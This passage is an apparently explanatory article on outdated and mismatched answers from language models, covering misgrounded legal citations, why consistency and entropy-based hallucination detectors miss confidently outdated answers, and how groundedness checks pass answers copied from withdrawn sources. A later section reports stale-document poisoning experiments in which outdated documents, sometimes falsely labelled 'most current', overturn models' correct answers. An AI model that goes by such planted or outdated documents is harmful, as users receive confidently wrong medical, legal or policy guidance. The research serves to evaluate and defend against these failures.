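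Programmers can test an answer by running the code. When Misra and colleagues showed GPT-4.1-mini the error messages from its failed programs and let it try again, its success rate rose from 44% to 68%. Someone who reads the wrong country's tax rule gets no error message and may first learn of the mistake from a penalty notice.

### Sources that don't support the answer

A citation can make a mismatched answer look reliable. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) reports a spring 2024 test of 202 legal questions on three commercial research tools that search legal databases and cite what they find. The paper calls an answer "misgrounded" if it is correct but cites a source that it misinterprets or that doesn't apply. One example is an answer that says the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage and cites *Miranda v. Arizona*. The statement was true and the case is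 real, but *Miranda* concerns the rights of suspects in police custody.

This definition combines two faults that call for different checks. It is clearer to keep "misgrounded" for a real source that does not establish the claim, and to treat a source that supports the claim but doesn't apply to the question as inapplicable:

| Citation | Does the source exist? | Does it support the claim? | Does it apply to the question? |
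|---|---|---|---|
| Invented | No | – | – |
| Misgrounded | Yes | No | – |
| Inapplicable | Yes | Yes | No |
| Sound | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Looking up the source is enough to expose an invented one. To catch a misgrounded citation, someone has to read it. The tool Westlaw AI-Assisted Research stated that the Supreme Court had established a rule about repaying fraudulent loans in *Robers v. United States*, when the court had held the opposite. (The statement was false, so the study graded it as incorrect rather than misgrounded.)

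Even a careful reader may not notice that a source doesn't apply. A decision of California's highest court on state employment law may fully support an answer's claim, but it doesn't bind a court in Texas. To catch the mismatch, the reader has to know where the dispute is and which courts have authority there. In the study, the tool Lexis+ AI answered a question about deadlines under a bankruptcy rule by citing a case about deadlines in tax court.

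The tools gave false or misgrounded answers to between 17% and 33% of the questions. Inapplicable sources contributed to 38% of these failures for Lexis+ AI, 34% for Ask Practical Law AI and 23% for Westlaw's tool. These figures include both overruled cases and cases from the wrong court or jurisdiction, so they don't separate outdated sources from mismatched ones. The tools are more than two years old, and LexisNexis released a new version soon after the test.

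Other studies group these errors even more broadly. *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?* (2026) counts as fabrication any citation of an article that is wrong, repealed or nonexistent. By that measure, three models fabricated 0% to 6% of direct citations to the European Union's data protection law and 60% to 77% of those to Saudi Arabia's. These rates combine repealed articles, which were once law, with articles that never existed. A model that cites repealed articles needs the current text, whereas a wrong article number might come from confusing two laws or from a guess.

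### When the model should have asked

Suppose a user asks for the emergency number and gives no hint of where they are, and the model answers "911". The answer is correct if the user is in Mexico but mismatched if they are in Spain. In both cases the model made the same mistake of answering as if the number applied everywhere, when it had no basis for choosing between the two countries.

*WildSEEK* (2026) treats unstated US assumptions as a fault in their own right. When the user's country is unknown, a response scores 0 if it uses US institutions or laws as though they applied everywhere, and 1 if it says the information is specific to the US. The rule is practical for grading real conversations because graders don't need to know where the user lives. It covers only American defaults, so it would miss a response that assumed British law without saying so.

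Wang and Suresh recommend that a model ask for the user's location or state at the start which country its answer covers. They also note that frequent questions are tiresome, particularly for newcomers who don't know a country's official terms. The choice should depend on how much trouble an extra question would cause. Someone who needs an ambulance should get both numbers at once, each labelled with its country, while someone planning a tax return has time to say where they live.

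A question can also be ambiguous because a word has more than one meaning. "How long is the course?" could refer to a university course or a golf course, and knowing the user's country and the date would not settle it. Zhang and Choi argue for treating this kind of ambiguity separately from missing context. Asking the user to clarify may resolve either one, but a system that already knows the user's location can often supply missing context without asking.

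### Whether every false answer is true somewhere

One objection to the definition of a mismatched answer is that nearly any false claim is true under some conditions, if only in a novel or an imaginary country. If those conditions counted, nearly every fabricated answer would also be mismatched, and the definition wouldn't distinguish the two.

An answer counts as right for a different place, version or case only if it meets two requirements. A real source must state that the answer holds under particular conditions, and a reasonable person who asked the question without stating those conditions might have meant them. "Sixtus VI" fails as an answer to who is pope because no real source names such a pope. A drinking age of 18 given to an American passes because it is the law in Britain and many people who ask about the drinking age are British. Code for Qiskit 2.0 passes even if the user asked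 for version 1.3, because another user who asked only for Qiskit code could have meant 2.0.

Deciding what a reasonable person might mean takes judgment, so researchers who want consistent labels have to fix the list of conditions in advance. Mor-Lan and colleagues aimed to include only countries with at least a million native speakers of the language. The cutoff is arbitrary and excludes some people who ask such questions, but it stops a grader from searching the whole world for a place where an answer happens to be true.

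As with outdated answers, a match can be a coincidence when few answers are possible. A model that picks a drinking age at random between 18 and 21 will usually match the law of some country. Search systems have a related problem when a page answers a narrower question than the one asked. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (Hu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) shows this with pages about the United States offered for questions about the world.

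The second requirement also applies to the answer about Bilić and NK Lokomotiva. That answer is fabricated even if the model confused the club with Lokomotiv Moscow, because someone who asks about the Croatian club in 2026 is unlikely to mean the Russian club as it was thirteen years earlier.

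## Why consistency and confidence checks miss outdated answers

Asking a model the same question several times exposes many fabricated answers, because they tend to change from one run to the next. Several widely used detectors automate this test or measure the model's certainty in some other way. But a model can be just as certain of an answer that went out of date after training as of one that is still correct.

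### How the checks work

The check that needs the least computation uses the probabilities the model gave to the words it wrote. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) illustrates this with two unfinished sentences. After "Lionel Messi is a", a model is likely to give "footballer" a high probability, because its training text probably mentions Messi often. After "John Smith is a", it may spread the probability over many professions, and the one it writes is likely to be wrong. To score a sentence, the paper takes the negative logarithm of each token's probability and either averages the results or keeps the largest. A token with a probability of 0.9 contributes 0.11 and one with a probability of 0.2 contributes 1.61, so a higher score means the model was less certain.

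Another check, called P(True), prompts the model with its own answer and the options "true" and "false", and uses the probability the model gives to "true" as its confidence.

Commercial services often withhold token probabilities, so Manakul and colleagues designed SelfCheckGPT to need only text. The model answers a request once at temperature 0, a setting that favors the most likely words, and then 20 more times with random sampling. For each sentence of the first answer, a language model judges whether each of the 20 other answers supports it. "Yes" counts as 0, "no" as 1 and anything else as 0.5, and the sentence's score is the average, so a higher score means less support.

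The SelfCheckGPT paper tested its method on 238 Wikipedia-style passages written by GPT-3, mostly about people. Human annotators found 73% of the 1,908 sentences at least partly inaccurate and 40% entirely invented. On a measure where guessing would score 73 and a perfect detector 100, SelfCheckGPT scored 93, compared with 83 and 88 for the two token-probability scores.

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, compare short answers by meaning. They sample ten answers and put two of them in the same cluster if each implies the other in the context of the question. "Paris" and "It's Paris" therefore count as one answer. They add up the probabilities of the answers in each cluster, rescale the totals so that they sum to 1, and compute

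SE = −Σ p(c) log p(c)

where the sum runs over the meaning clusters c, and p(c) is the share of the probability in cluster c. If the token probabilities are unavailable, p(c) can be the share of the samples in the cluster, which works about as well.

Suppose someone asks a model ten times who coaches a football club. These are invented cases, with the entropy in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms:

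| Ten sampled answers | Semantic entropy | Kind of answer |
|---|---|---|
| All ten name the current coach | 0 | Correct |
| All ten name a former coach | 0 | Outdated |
| Four invented names, given 4, 3, 2 and 1 times | 1.28 | Fabricated |
| A former coach six times, the current one four times | 0.67 | Outdated or correct |

When all ten answers fall in one cluster, p(c) is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the entropy is 0 no matter whom the answers name. In the third row, the four terms are 0.37, 0.36, 0.32 and 0.23, for a total of 1.28. A threshold of 0.5 would flag the invented names and the divided answers, but it would pass answers that name the former coach as well as those that name the current one.

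Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy detected wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.698 for P(True) and 0.691 for an entropy measure that ignores meaning. Some of semantic entropy's errors came from how it clustered answers. When a model gave the launch date of a television service as "1998" in some samples and "1 October 1998" in others, the method counted these as different answers and treated the model as uncertain.

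The review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* describes an answer as more trustworthy when a model's repeated answers to the same question agree, and suggests semantic entropy as a safety gate in clinical work. If a model had thoroughly learned a dose from a guideline that doctors have since revised, its answers could agree on the old dose and pass that gate every time.

### The argument in four steps

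The reason these checks can fail on outdated answers is easiest to examine as an argument:

1. The checks use only the model's own distribution of answers, meaning the probability it gives to each possible answer.
2. If the model learned a fact well before the fact changed, that distribution is concentrated on the old answer.
3. Nothing in the distribution records what happened after the training data ended.
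4. The checks therefore can't separate an outdated answer from a current one.

If the club's coach resigns a month after a model's training data end, the model's weights are the same as if the coach had stayed. The same question therefore produces the same distribution of answers, and any score computed from that distribution is also the same. This follows from steps 1 and 3 alone. Step 2 adds that the score will be low, so the outdated answer passes. If the model were unsure of the coach's name, the check might flag the answer, but it would do the same if the coach had stayed.

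Entropy, semantic entropy and SelfCheckGPT are all functions of the model's own probabilities, so none of them can measure how far the model departs from a better-informed reference. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) makes this point about detectors of fabrication in long answers and concludes that a detector without access to the model's internals needs some outside reference.

Step 3 leaves open one way that a check might detect outdated answers. A model's distribution can't record a resignation that hasn't happened yet, but it may reflect how often resignations happen. If a club changed coach every year in the training text, the distribution may be more spread out for the coach's name than for who wrote *Hamlet*. Over a large set of facts, uncertainty might then be higher for those more likely to have changed. A check could therefore pick them out better than chance without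 any information about the changes themselves, though only an experiment can show whether it does.

Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, not outdated answers that a model gives consistently. An answer is arbitrary if an irrelevant detail, such as the random draw, decides what the model says. For example, when asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model might name the right protein variant in one run and the wrong one in the next. The researchers describe the method as unsuited to consistent errors learned from training data. In the University of Oxford's *Major research into ‘hallucinating’ generative models advances reliability of artificial intelligence*, Farquhar said, "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that."

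OATML's blog post *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* lists the cases the method will miss, including models trained into an incorrect set of facts and models whose training doesn't apply to a new setting or context. Outdated answers fit the second description better, because the training text was right when people wrote it. Mismatched answers fit it too. A model that applies American rules can give the user in Leeds the same wrong answer ten times out of ten, that the tax year ends on December 31.

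Farquhar and colleagues counted every wrong answer as an error to detect, whatever its cause, and did not score outdated answers separately. The average of 0.790 is therefore weak evidence of how well outdated answers can be detected.

### How the detectors scored on changed facts

Elbadry and colleagues tested existing detectors on changed facts directly, using their dated questions. They asked whether each detector gave higher scores to questions about facts that had changed since a model's cutoff than to questions about facts that had not. To keep the year in the question from giving the answer away, they used only years after the cutoff. These are some of the results, averaged over the six models:

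| Detector | What it measures | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Probability of the model's chosen token | 0.52 |
| Token entropy | Spread of probability over possible tokens | 0.53 |
| Semantic entropy | Spread of sampled answers over meanings | 0.54 |
| Answer length | Number of tokens in the answer | 0.54 |
| CCS | Whether activations treat a statement and its negation as opposites | 0.53 |
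| SAPLMA | Whether activations resemble those for true statements | 0.55 |
| Semantic entropy probe | Semantic entropy, predicted from activations | 0.56 |

The eight methods that use only the model's output averaged between 0.49 and 0.54, and the three that read its activations for truth or uncertainty averaged between 0.53 and 0.56, all close to chance. Semantic entropy did no better than the length of the answer. Reading the activations hardly helped these three methods, but a probe that Elbadry and colleagues trained to detect changed facts averaged 0.87 on the same questions.

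That comparison is unfair, as they acknowledge, because they trained only their own probe on examples labelled as changed or unchanged. They present the table as a test of the prediction that methods built to measure truth or uncertainty would fail to measure change. The prediction held, and the loophole in step 3 was small for these models and facts.

### Whether outdated answers look certain

Elbadry and colleagues attribute most of the gap to the models recalling old answers with confidence (step 2 of the argument), but their figures only partly support this.

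They set a threshold at the 80th percentile of entropy, which should flag roughly the most uncertain fifth of the answers. It missed 55% of the stale-recall answers, those naming someone who had already left before the model's cutoff. The miss rate ranged from 37% for Llama-3.1 to 72% for Qwen-2.5, which gave very few such answers. The check is a poor safeguard because it misses more than half of these errors, but it still caught 45% of them, compared with the 20% that flagging a fifth of the answers at random would catch.

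Only 31% of the stale-recall answers had lower entropy than the median correct answer, compared with about half if old answers were as certain as correct ones. Most stale-recall answers were therefore less certain than a typical correct answer, even if many were still certain enough to pass.

The choice of measure makes a large difference. In a simulation where a system could look up only 20% of the questions, choosing them by the entropy of the first token found 45% of the outdated facts. Choosing them by semantic entropy found 24%, hardly better than the 20% found by choosing at random. One possible reason is that a small number of samples can hide mild doubt. If a model gives the old name a probability of 95%, there is about a 60% chance that ten samples will all agree, and their semantic entropy will then be zero, as it would be if the model were completely certain. The token probabilities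 would still show the remaining 5%. Elbadry and colleagues call stale-recall answers "perfectly self-consistent", which roughly fits the result for semantic entropy but not the one for first-token entropy.

To keep invented names out of the comparison, they also ran a simulation with four of the models that counted only answers naming someone who had held the post. With the same limit of 20%, semantic entropy found 22% of the outdated answers, and the best of nine methods based on confidence or correctness found 34%.

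Stale-recall answers are also an imperfect test of step 2, which concerns facts that changed after training, like the pope's name for a model whose data ended in early 2025. In stale-recall cases, the person named had left before the training data ended, so the data may well have contained the successor's name too, and some doubt between the two is unsurprising. A model trained before the change had no competing name to learn, so its answer may well be more certain, which would make the 45% figure too optimistic for everyday outdated answers. Elbadry and colleagues don't report the threshold results for answers about facts that changed after training. Comparing the entropy of those answers with that of correct answers about equally well-known facts would be a more direct test.

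The near-chance scores are also inconclusive, because these small models were so often wrong about facts that had not changed. Of Llama-3.1's classified answers about unchanged facts, 538 were right and 2,394 were wrong, an error rate of 82%. Across the six models, the rate ranged from 76% to 92%. Many of those wrong answers were probably guesses, which a good uncertainty measure should flag, but this test counts every flag on an unchanged fact against the detector.

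Suppose all of Llama-3.1's answers about changed facts are wrong. A detector that gives every wrong answer a score of 1 and every right answer a score of 0 would then have an AUROC of only 0.59 for separating answers about changed facts from answers about unchanged ones. If we pair a random answer about a changed fact with a random answer about an unchanged one, the second answer is right in 18% of pairs, and the detector ranks those pairs correctly. In the other 82%, both answers are wrong, so the scores tie, and a tie counts as half. The AUROC is therefore 0.18 + 0.82/2 = 0.59.

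The same calculation gives 0.54 to 0.62 for the six models. These figures are approximate because the counts cover every year in the dataset, while the AUROC test covered only the years after each cutoff. Even so, a flawless detector of wrong answers would not have scored much better than the real detectors, which averaged 0.49 to 0.56. Their low scores show that uncertainty doesn't measure whether a fact has changed, but not that outdated answers always look certain.

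### Errors that a model repeats

Other researchers have studied consistent errors without asking whether the wrong answers were once correct. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) took a model's most likely answer to a question and sampled 15 more. If the answer was wrong and all 16 meant the same thing, they called it a self-consistent error. They tested nine Qwen and Llama models, with between 1 and 72 billion parameters, on questions from TriviaQA and science questions from SciQ.

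Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly, so these made up a growing share of the total. Farquhar and colleagues had concluded that arbitrary errors were a main kind of error in the models of 2024. If the trend that Tan and colleagues found has continued, sampling will catch a smaller share of a larger model's errors.

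Tan and colleagues then tested detectors on each kind of error separately, pairing equal numbers of wrong answers with correct ones. The ranges below cover four models and both question sets:

| Detector | AUROC on inconsistent errors | AUROC on self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
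| Probe for correctness | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |

The result for semantic entropy is nearly true by definition, because Tan and colleagues selected these errors for agreement between samples, which makes their entropy close to zero. Correct answers sometimes vary a little and can then look less certain than the errors, which would explain scores below 0.5. The results for the other methods in the table are more informative because those methods don't depend on agreement between samples. They also did worse on self-consistent errors, although the probe remained useful. The probe usually did less well when Tan and colleagues trained it on one question set and tested it on the other, scoring between 0.69 and 0.79.

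Outdated answers are probably a small part of these self-consistent errors, since the answers to most trivia and science questions don't change. Tan and colleagues don't establish the causes, but they suggest common misconceptions in the training data or biases from a later stage of training. Checking each error against a dated record of past correct answers would show how many were once right.

Fabricated answers can be consistent too. Chakrabarti had Qwen3 models write long answers, used Claude with web search to check each claim, and measured semantic entropy, or how much the meaning varies across repeated samples, on the unsupported ones. When several unsupported claims came in a row, the later ones had 28% to 34% lower entropy than the first. There were also nearly four times as many later claims (10,900) as first ones (2,858).

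Chakrabarti attributes this to the model continuing from what it has already written. A model that invents a degree from a certain university in a biography might then name a professor there, and the second invention would have lower entropy than the first. This makes the warning weaker but doesn't remove it, because the later claims still had some entropy. It also means that low entropy can't show that a wrong answer is outdated, because the answer might instead be a common misconception or an invention that follows from an earlier one.

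### Comparing different models

Asking a second model might help when asking the same model repeatedly doesn't. The second model has its own distribution of answers, so step 1 of the argument no longer holds.

Manakul and colleagues tried scoring GPT-3's sentences with the average token probabilities of another model, LLaMA. This scored 75 on a measure where guessing scores 73, while GPT-3's own probabilities scored 83. They think this is because models differ in style, so one model can give a low probability to a true sentence that it would have worded differently. Comparing the meanings of the two models' answers avoids this problem.

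Tan and colleagues found that models seldom share their consistent errors. Of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, only 9.6% led Llama-3.1-70B to make the same one consistently. They built a detector on this finding. A second model, the verifier, processes the question and the first model's answer, and a probe reads the verifier's activations. The final score combines this probe with one on the first model:

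score = (1 − λ) · s₁ + λ · s₂

Here s₁ is the score from the first model's activations, s₂ is the score from the verifier's activations, and λ is a weight between 0 and 1, chosen on separate validation data. Earlier methods sampled answers from both models and needed 10 to 20 extra answers per question. This method needs the verifier to process the text only once.

The combined score improved detection of self-consistent errors for every model and question set. For Llama-3.1-8B on science questions, with a probe trained on trivia, AUROC rose from 0.73 to 0.83. Larger verifiers helped more. When Qwen2.5-72B verified a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family, the best λ was 1, so the combined score did not use the smaller model's activations. Part of the gain may come from a larger model answering more of the questions correctly.

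A larger verifier is no help with an event that happened after its own training, so for outdated answers the cutoff matters more than the size. Suppose that one model's data end in December 2022 and another's in December 2024, and that each reliably names whoever was coach when its data ended:

| When the coach changed | Older model names | Newer model names | Result of the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
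| 2021 | New coach | New coach | They agree and are right |
| 2023 | Old coach | New coach | They disagree, which exposes the change |
| 2025 | Old coach | Old coach | They agree and are wrong |

The comparison helps only in the middle row. The number of questions in that row depends on the gap between the models' cutoffs. Elbadry and colleagues' dataset contains 985 questions about facts that changed between Llama-2's cutoff in September 2022 and Qwen-2.5's in June 2024, but only 128 about facts that changed in the three months between Mistral's cutoff and Llama-3.1's.

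Even in the middle row, comparing models works only if the newer model has learned the new name. Qwen-2.5 was wrong in 92% of its classified answers about unchanged facts, so if it disagreed with an older model, the error would often be its own. Disagreement is a reason to look the answer up, but the later cutoff is only weak evidence about which model is right.

The bottom row applies to anyone who compares today's leading models on recent news. The current Claude models' training data run to June 2026 and GPT-6 Astra's to April, so a comparison without web search might expose a change from May, if Claude's training data covered it well enough, but would not expose one from July. The low overlap that Tan and colleagues found doesn't apply here, because their questions mostly have fixed answers, on which two models can go wrong in different ways. When a fact changes after both cutoffs, both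 models have the same old answer to learn, and the better they learned it, the more reliably they will agree. A majority vote among the three assistants that still named Francis as pope in late May 2025 would have confirmed the error.

Consistency checks can also miss mismatched answers when models share an assumption, such as the American defaults that Mor-Lan and colleagues found. Two models that assume the user is in the United States will agree on the emergency number, and both can be wrong for a user in Spain. If the samples are split between "911" and "112", the entropy is high even though neither number is invented.

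An outside text can supply information that a second model lacks. Manakul and colleagues also compared GPT-3's passages with the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article instead of with the model's other samples. The correlation between their scores and the human ratings rose from 0.78 to 0.86. If a fact has changed, though, the text has to be newer than the change, because a paragraph written before a team replaced its coach would match an answer that names the former coach.

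## Why an answer can match its source and still be out of date

When a system answers from documents, its developers can check whether each answer agrees with them. This is called a groundedness or faithfulness check, and it can expose an invented detail even if the model repeats it in every run. But it doesn't test whether the documents are current, so an answer copied from a withdrawn medical guideline passes.

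### How a groundedness check works

*A Comparative Study of Language Models for Khmer Retrieval-Augmented Question Answering* (2026) sets out the two steps of a common version, from the software library RAGAS. A language model acting as a judge first breaks the answer into short statements. It then decides whether the retrieved text supports each one. The score is

faithfulness = supported statements / all statements

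Suppose a shop's assistant tells a customer, "You can return the shoes within 30 days, and the refund takes a week." If the shop's returns policy gives 30 days but doesn't mention how long refunds take, the score is 1/2.

*WinSyn* (2026) uses a variant of this check in which the judge is told to give half credit for partial support and to count common knowledge as supported. Michaels and Johnson (2026), in *DS@GT ARC at LongEval*, ran the check twice on answers to 47 scientific questions, once against all ten documents supplied with each question and once against only the documents the answer cited. GPT-5.5 scored 0.56 against all ten documents and 0.42 against the cited ones, so some of its claims had support in a document other than the one it cited.

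Deciding whether a text supports a claim takes more than matching words. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) gives the example of the claim that an account exceeded its limit. The judge has to find the account's value and the limit, make sure their units and dates match, and compare them, because an answer can contain the right numbers and still be wrong about which is larger.

This kind of check would probably have caught the unsupported quotations about the Birmingham refuse strike, but it also raises false alarms. In *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026), RAGAS gave all 20 responses in a small test less than a perfect score, including five that the author had judged free of unsupported claims. It counts advice, calculations from the supplied figures and even "I don't have that information" as unsupported. A model can also raise its score by writing less. *Precision Is Not Faithfulness*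 (2026) reports that, among leading models, the one with the highest faithfulness score covered only 46% of the relevant facts.

A better judge and a separate score for coverage could reduce these problems. Neither would help with an outdated source.

### What the check leaves out

Whether a source supports an answer depends only on the two texts, and neither text changes when a rule does. Suppose the shop cut its return period from 30 days to 14 on January 1, 2026, but its assistant still retrieves the 2023 policy. The assistant gives the same answer from the same page on December 31 and January 2. A judge that compares only the answer and the page has to reach the same verdict on both days, although the answer was correct on the first and outdated on the second.

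WinSyn instructs the judge to measure grounding in the evidence, "not factual correctness". *Orbit AI* (2026), which evaluates assistants that answer questions from company documents, also scores correctness and faithfulness separately.

The check can favor the wrong answer. If the model has learned about the new return period and answers "14 days" while the retrieved page gives 30, the correct answer fails and the outdated one would have passed. Michaels and Johnson treat the low faithfulness of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 as a fault because these models seemed to answer mostly from what they had learned in training. That is reasonable if the documents are right, but if they are outdated, a model gets a low score for correctly ignoring them.

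It helps to separate four properties of a document. It is relevant if it is about the subject of the question, and it supports the answer if the answer follows from it. It is recent if someone wrote it not long before the question, and it applies if what it states still holds at the reference date. Here is how four documents compare when a customer asks the shop about returns in June 2026 and the assistant answers "30 days":

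| Document | Relevant? | Supports "30 days"? | Recent? | Applies in June 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returns policy from 2023 (30 days) | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Blog post from May 2026 that repeats the old rule | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Returns policy from January 2026 (14 days) | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Gift card terms from 2019, still in force | No | No | No | Yes |

Search programs mostly rank documents by relevance, groundedness checks test whether a document supports the answer, and a publication date shows how recent the document is. None of these establishes that the document applies. The blog post is relevant and recent, and it supports the answer, but the answer is still wrong. Old documents can also remain in force. For example, the US Constitution, written in 1787, still requires a president to be at least 35.

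*Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026) describes the same problem in legal software. Programs that reason about legal rules rely on the search to return the right version of each rule, but ranking by relevance doesn't guarantee that.

### How often an old document overturns a correct answer

In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) tested what happens when a model knows the current answer but receives an outdated document. They collected 317 cases in which official guidance or rules had changed: 87 in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in platform policy. Each case has a question, a current answer, a superseded answer and a document supporting each answer. One such change came in 2024, when the US Supreme Court overruled *Chevron*, a decision that for four decades had required courts to defer to federal agencies.

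Their first measure, P, is the share of correct answers that an outdated document overturns:

P = answers that become wrong with the outdated document / answers that are correct without any document

For example, Llama-3.1-70B answered 64 of the 87 medical questions correctly on its own. With the outdated document in the prompt, 58 of those answers were no longer correct, so P is 58/64, or 91%. P excludes the other 23 questions because the document can't have caused errors that the model already made. An unclear answer counts as overturned even if it doesn't repeat the old recommendation.

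Leaving out the model's own errors matters because there were many. Without documents, the 12 models in the study gave the current answer to between 61% and 90% of the medical questions, compared with 88% to 100% of questions about a separate set of changes that were many years old.

The wording of the prompt made a large difference. Ahmed and colleagues varied the heading above the outdated document and whether they told the model to follow the document if it conflicted with prior knowledge. These are the shares of correct medical answers that the document overturned:

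| Prompt | Qwen2.5-7B (51 questions) | Llama-3.1-8B (53 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral heading, no instruction | 37% | 30% |
| "Most current" heading, no instruction | 61% | 34% |
| Neutral heading, told to follow the document | 75% | 66% |
| "Most current" heading, told to follow the document | 76% | 66% |

With a neutral heading, the instruction to follow the document turned 19 more correct answers wrong in each model and corrected none. These higher figures partly measure obedience, since a model that repeats an old recommendation after being given this instruction has done what the prompt asked. They are still relevant to companies that use such instructions to stop their assistants from answering from memory.

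The neutral prompt better shows what an outdated document does on its own, but its results in medicine come from only 19 overturned answers for Qwen and 16 for Llama. The 95% confidence interval for the share of correct answers overturned is about 25% to 51% for Qwen and 20% to 44% for Llama. In the other three fields, the neutral prompt overturned 29% to 44% of Qwen's correct answers and 15% to 17% of Llama's. The effect therefore isn't limited to medicine, but its size depends heavily on the model.

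The widest comparison tested four open models in all four fields with the strongest prompt, which falsely labeled the document "most current" and told the model to follow it. P ranged from 17% in software to 91% in medicine, both for Llama-3.1-70B. Larger models did not consistently keep more of their correct answers. Llama-3.1-70B lost a larger share than the 8-billion-parameter Llama in medicine (91% against 66%) but a smaller share in software (17% against 29%).

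GPT-5.5, one of the strongest models in the spring of 2026, did no better in medicine. An outdated document overturned 74 of its 83 correct answers (89%). The paper doesn't state outright which prompt this test used, but its standard prompt told models to follow the document, so the 89% probably partly reflects that instruction and shouldn't be read as the error rate of an ordinary search assistant. In smaller samples from the other fields, the document overturned 12 of 46 correct answers in law, 2 of 18 in software and 2 of 15 in platform policy.

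To test whether any added text confuses the models, Ahmed and colleagues replaced the outdated medical documents with current ones and kept the instruction. Six open models then gave the current answer to at least 86 of the 87 questions, and the documents corrected 97% to 100% of the answers that had been wrong without them. The models could use a document, but they did little to tell current ones from outdated ones, since they followed the current ones almost every time and the outdated ones most of the time.

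A model may also label a document outdated or uncertain in one prompt and follow it in another. The researchers showed two small models each medical document with its date and the evaluation date, and asked whether the recommendation was current, superseded or uncertain. Qwen2.5-7B labeled 76 of the 87 outdated documents uncertain and only one superseded. Llama-3.1-8B labeled all 87 superseded, but also 39 of the 87 current ones. When instructed to follow the document, Qwen failed to give the current answer to 36 of the 49 questions whose document it had labeled uncertain. Llama failed on 35 of the 53 whose document it had labeled superseded.

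Each document in these experiments was a single line with a heading, a year and a recommendation. A real guideline has a title, a list of authors and many other details that might reveal its age, and a real search usually returns several documents that may disagree. These differences could make the effect weaker in practice, but a long official document might also be more persuasive than a single line, which could make the effect stronger.

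GPT-4o graded the written answers as current, superseded or unclear. Its grades matched the final human labels on 185 of 200 answers, but on only 42 of 50 in platform policy. The grades are accurate enough to establish an effect of this size, but not small differences between models.

### The same document on two dates

The outdated and current documents in these tests recommend different things, so a model might follow one more readily because of its content. Ahmed and colleagues removed this difference in a second experiment, using 50 changed recommendations for which official sources show when the old version stopped applying. The model saw the same document, question and two possible answers twice. Only the evaluation date changed, from a date when the document was still valid to one after it had been superseded.

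Their second measure, G, compares how often the model chose the old answer on the two dates:

G = old-answer rate while the document is valid − old-answer rate after it is superseded

A model that always chooses correctly has a G of 1, because the old answer is right on the earlier date and wrong on the later one. If a model chose the old answer 45 times out of 50 on the earlier dates and 39 times on the later ones, G would be 0.90 − 0.78 = 0.12.

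In one version, the prompt gave only the date of the document and the evaluation date. In two others, it also stated when the recommendation stopped applying, either in a sentence or in a small table:

| Model | G with dates only | G with the end stated in a sentence | G with the end stated in a table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
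| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.14 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

When the prompt gave only dates, Qwen2.5-72B switched from the old answer to the current one in 6 of the 50 cases, and Llama-3.1-70B in 7. When the prompt also stated the end of the valid period, in either a sentence or a table, Qwen switched in all 50 cases with both formats. Llama switched in 47 with the sentence and all 50 with the table.

Ahmed and colleagues conclude that large models can apply a clear rule about validity but don't reliably infer one from dates. The low scores could also arise because the dates don't show when a guideline stops being valid. A guideline from 2018 might hold for two years or for twenty. To switch to the new recommendation at the right point, the model would need to have learned when the change happened, and Llama 3.1 can't have learned about changes made after its training data ended in December 2023. Once the prompt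 states the end date, the model only has to compare two dates. Repeating the test on changes that the model can date correctly when asked directly would separate poor reasoning about dates from missing knowledge.

A low G also doesn't show that the model followed the outdated document, because G is 0 whether a model always chooses the old answer or always chooses the current one. The model had to pick one of two options, so its response couldn't include a note that guidance had changed or a request for a newer source, as it could in a normal conversation.

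Under either explanation, a system that has the date a document stopped applying should include that date in the prompt, at least for a large model, because the smaller models often failed to use it.

The researchers also examined how the evaluation date affects the answer inside the two large models. They took up to 20 cases in which each model scored the right answer higher on both dates. They ran the prompt with each date, then copied the activations at the position of the earlier date into the run with the later one. This moved the models back toward the old answer, by 23.1 logits in Qwen and 7.8 in Llama. A logit is a raw score that the model converts into a probability, and a shift of 7.8 multiplies the odds by about 2,400. Copying the activations at the document's own date moved the scores by less than 0.05.

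The size of the effect is not very surprising, because the copying took place at the first layer, where the activations still represent little more than the date itself. It had almost exactly the same effect as changing the date in the prompt. The later layers are more informative. There, the date's influence reached the answer partly through attention, the mechanism that moves information from one position in a text to another. Some of the same attention components also helped with ordinary date comparisons and with deciding whether a number exceeded a threshold. This suggests that the models were making a general comparison, which fits the view that the prompt with a stated end date mostly requires comparing dates.

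### Why the newest document can be the wrong one

The simplest remedy is to prefer newer documents. Ahmed and colleagues tried this with a re-ranker, a program that reorders search results before the model reads them. Their collection had one current and two outdated documents for each question, and the re-ranker scored each document as

score = 0.5 · similarity + 0.5 · recency + 0.1 · supersession

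Similarity measures how close the document's meaning is to the question. Recency runs from 0 for the oldest year in the collection to 1 for the newest. The last term is 1 if the document contains explicit language about replacing earlier guidance, and 0 otherwise. With correct dates, the share of answers that the researchers counted as poisoned by outdated documents fell in all four tests:

| Test | Ordinary search | With the re-ranker |
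|---|---|---|
| Law, Qwen2.5-7B | 64% | 54% |
| Law, GPT-4o | 70% | 61% |
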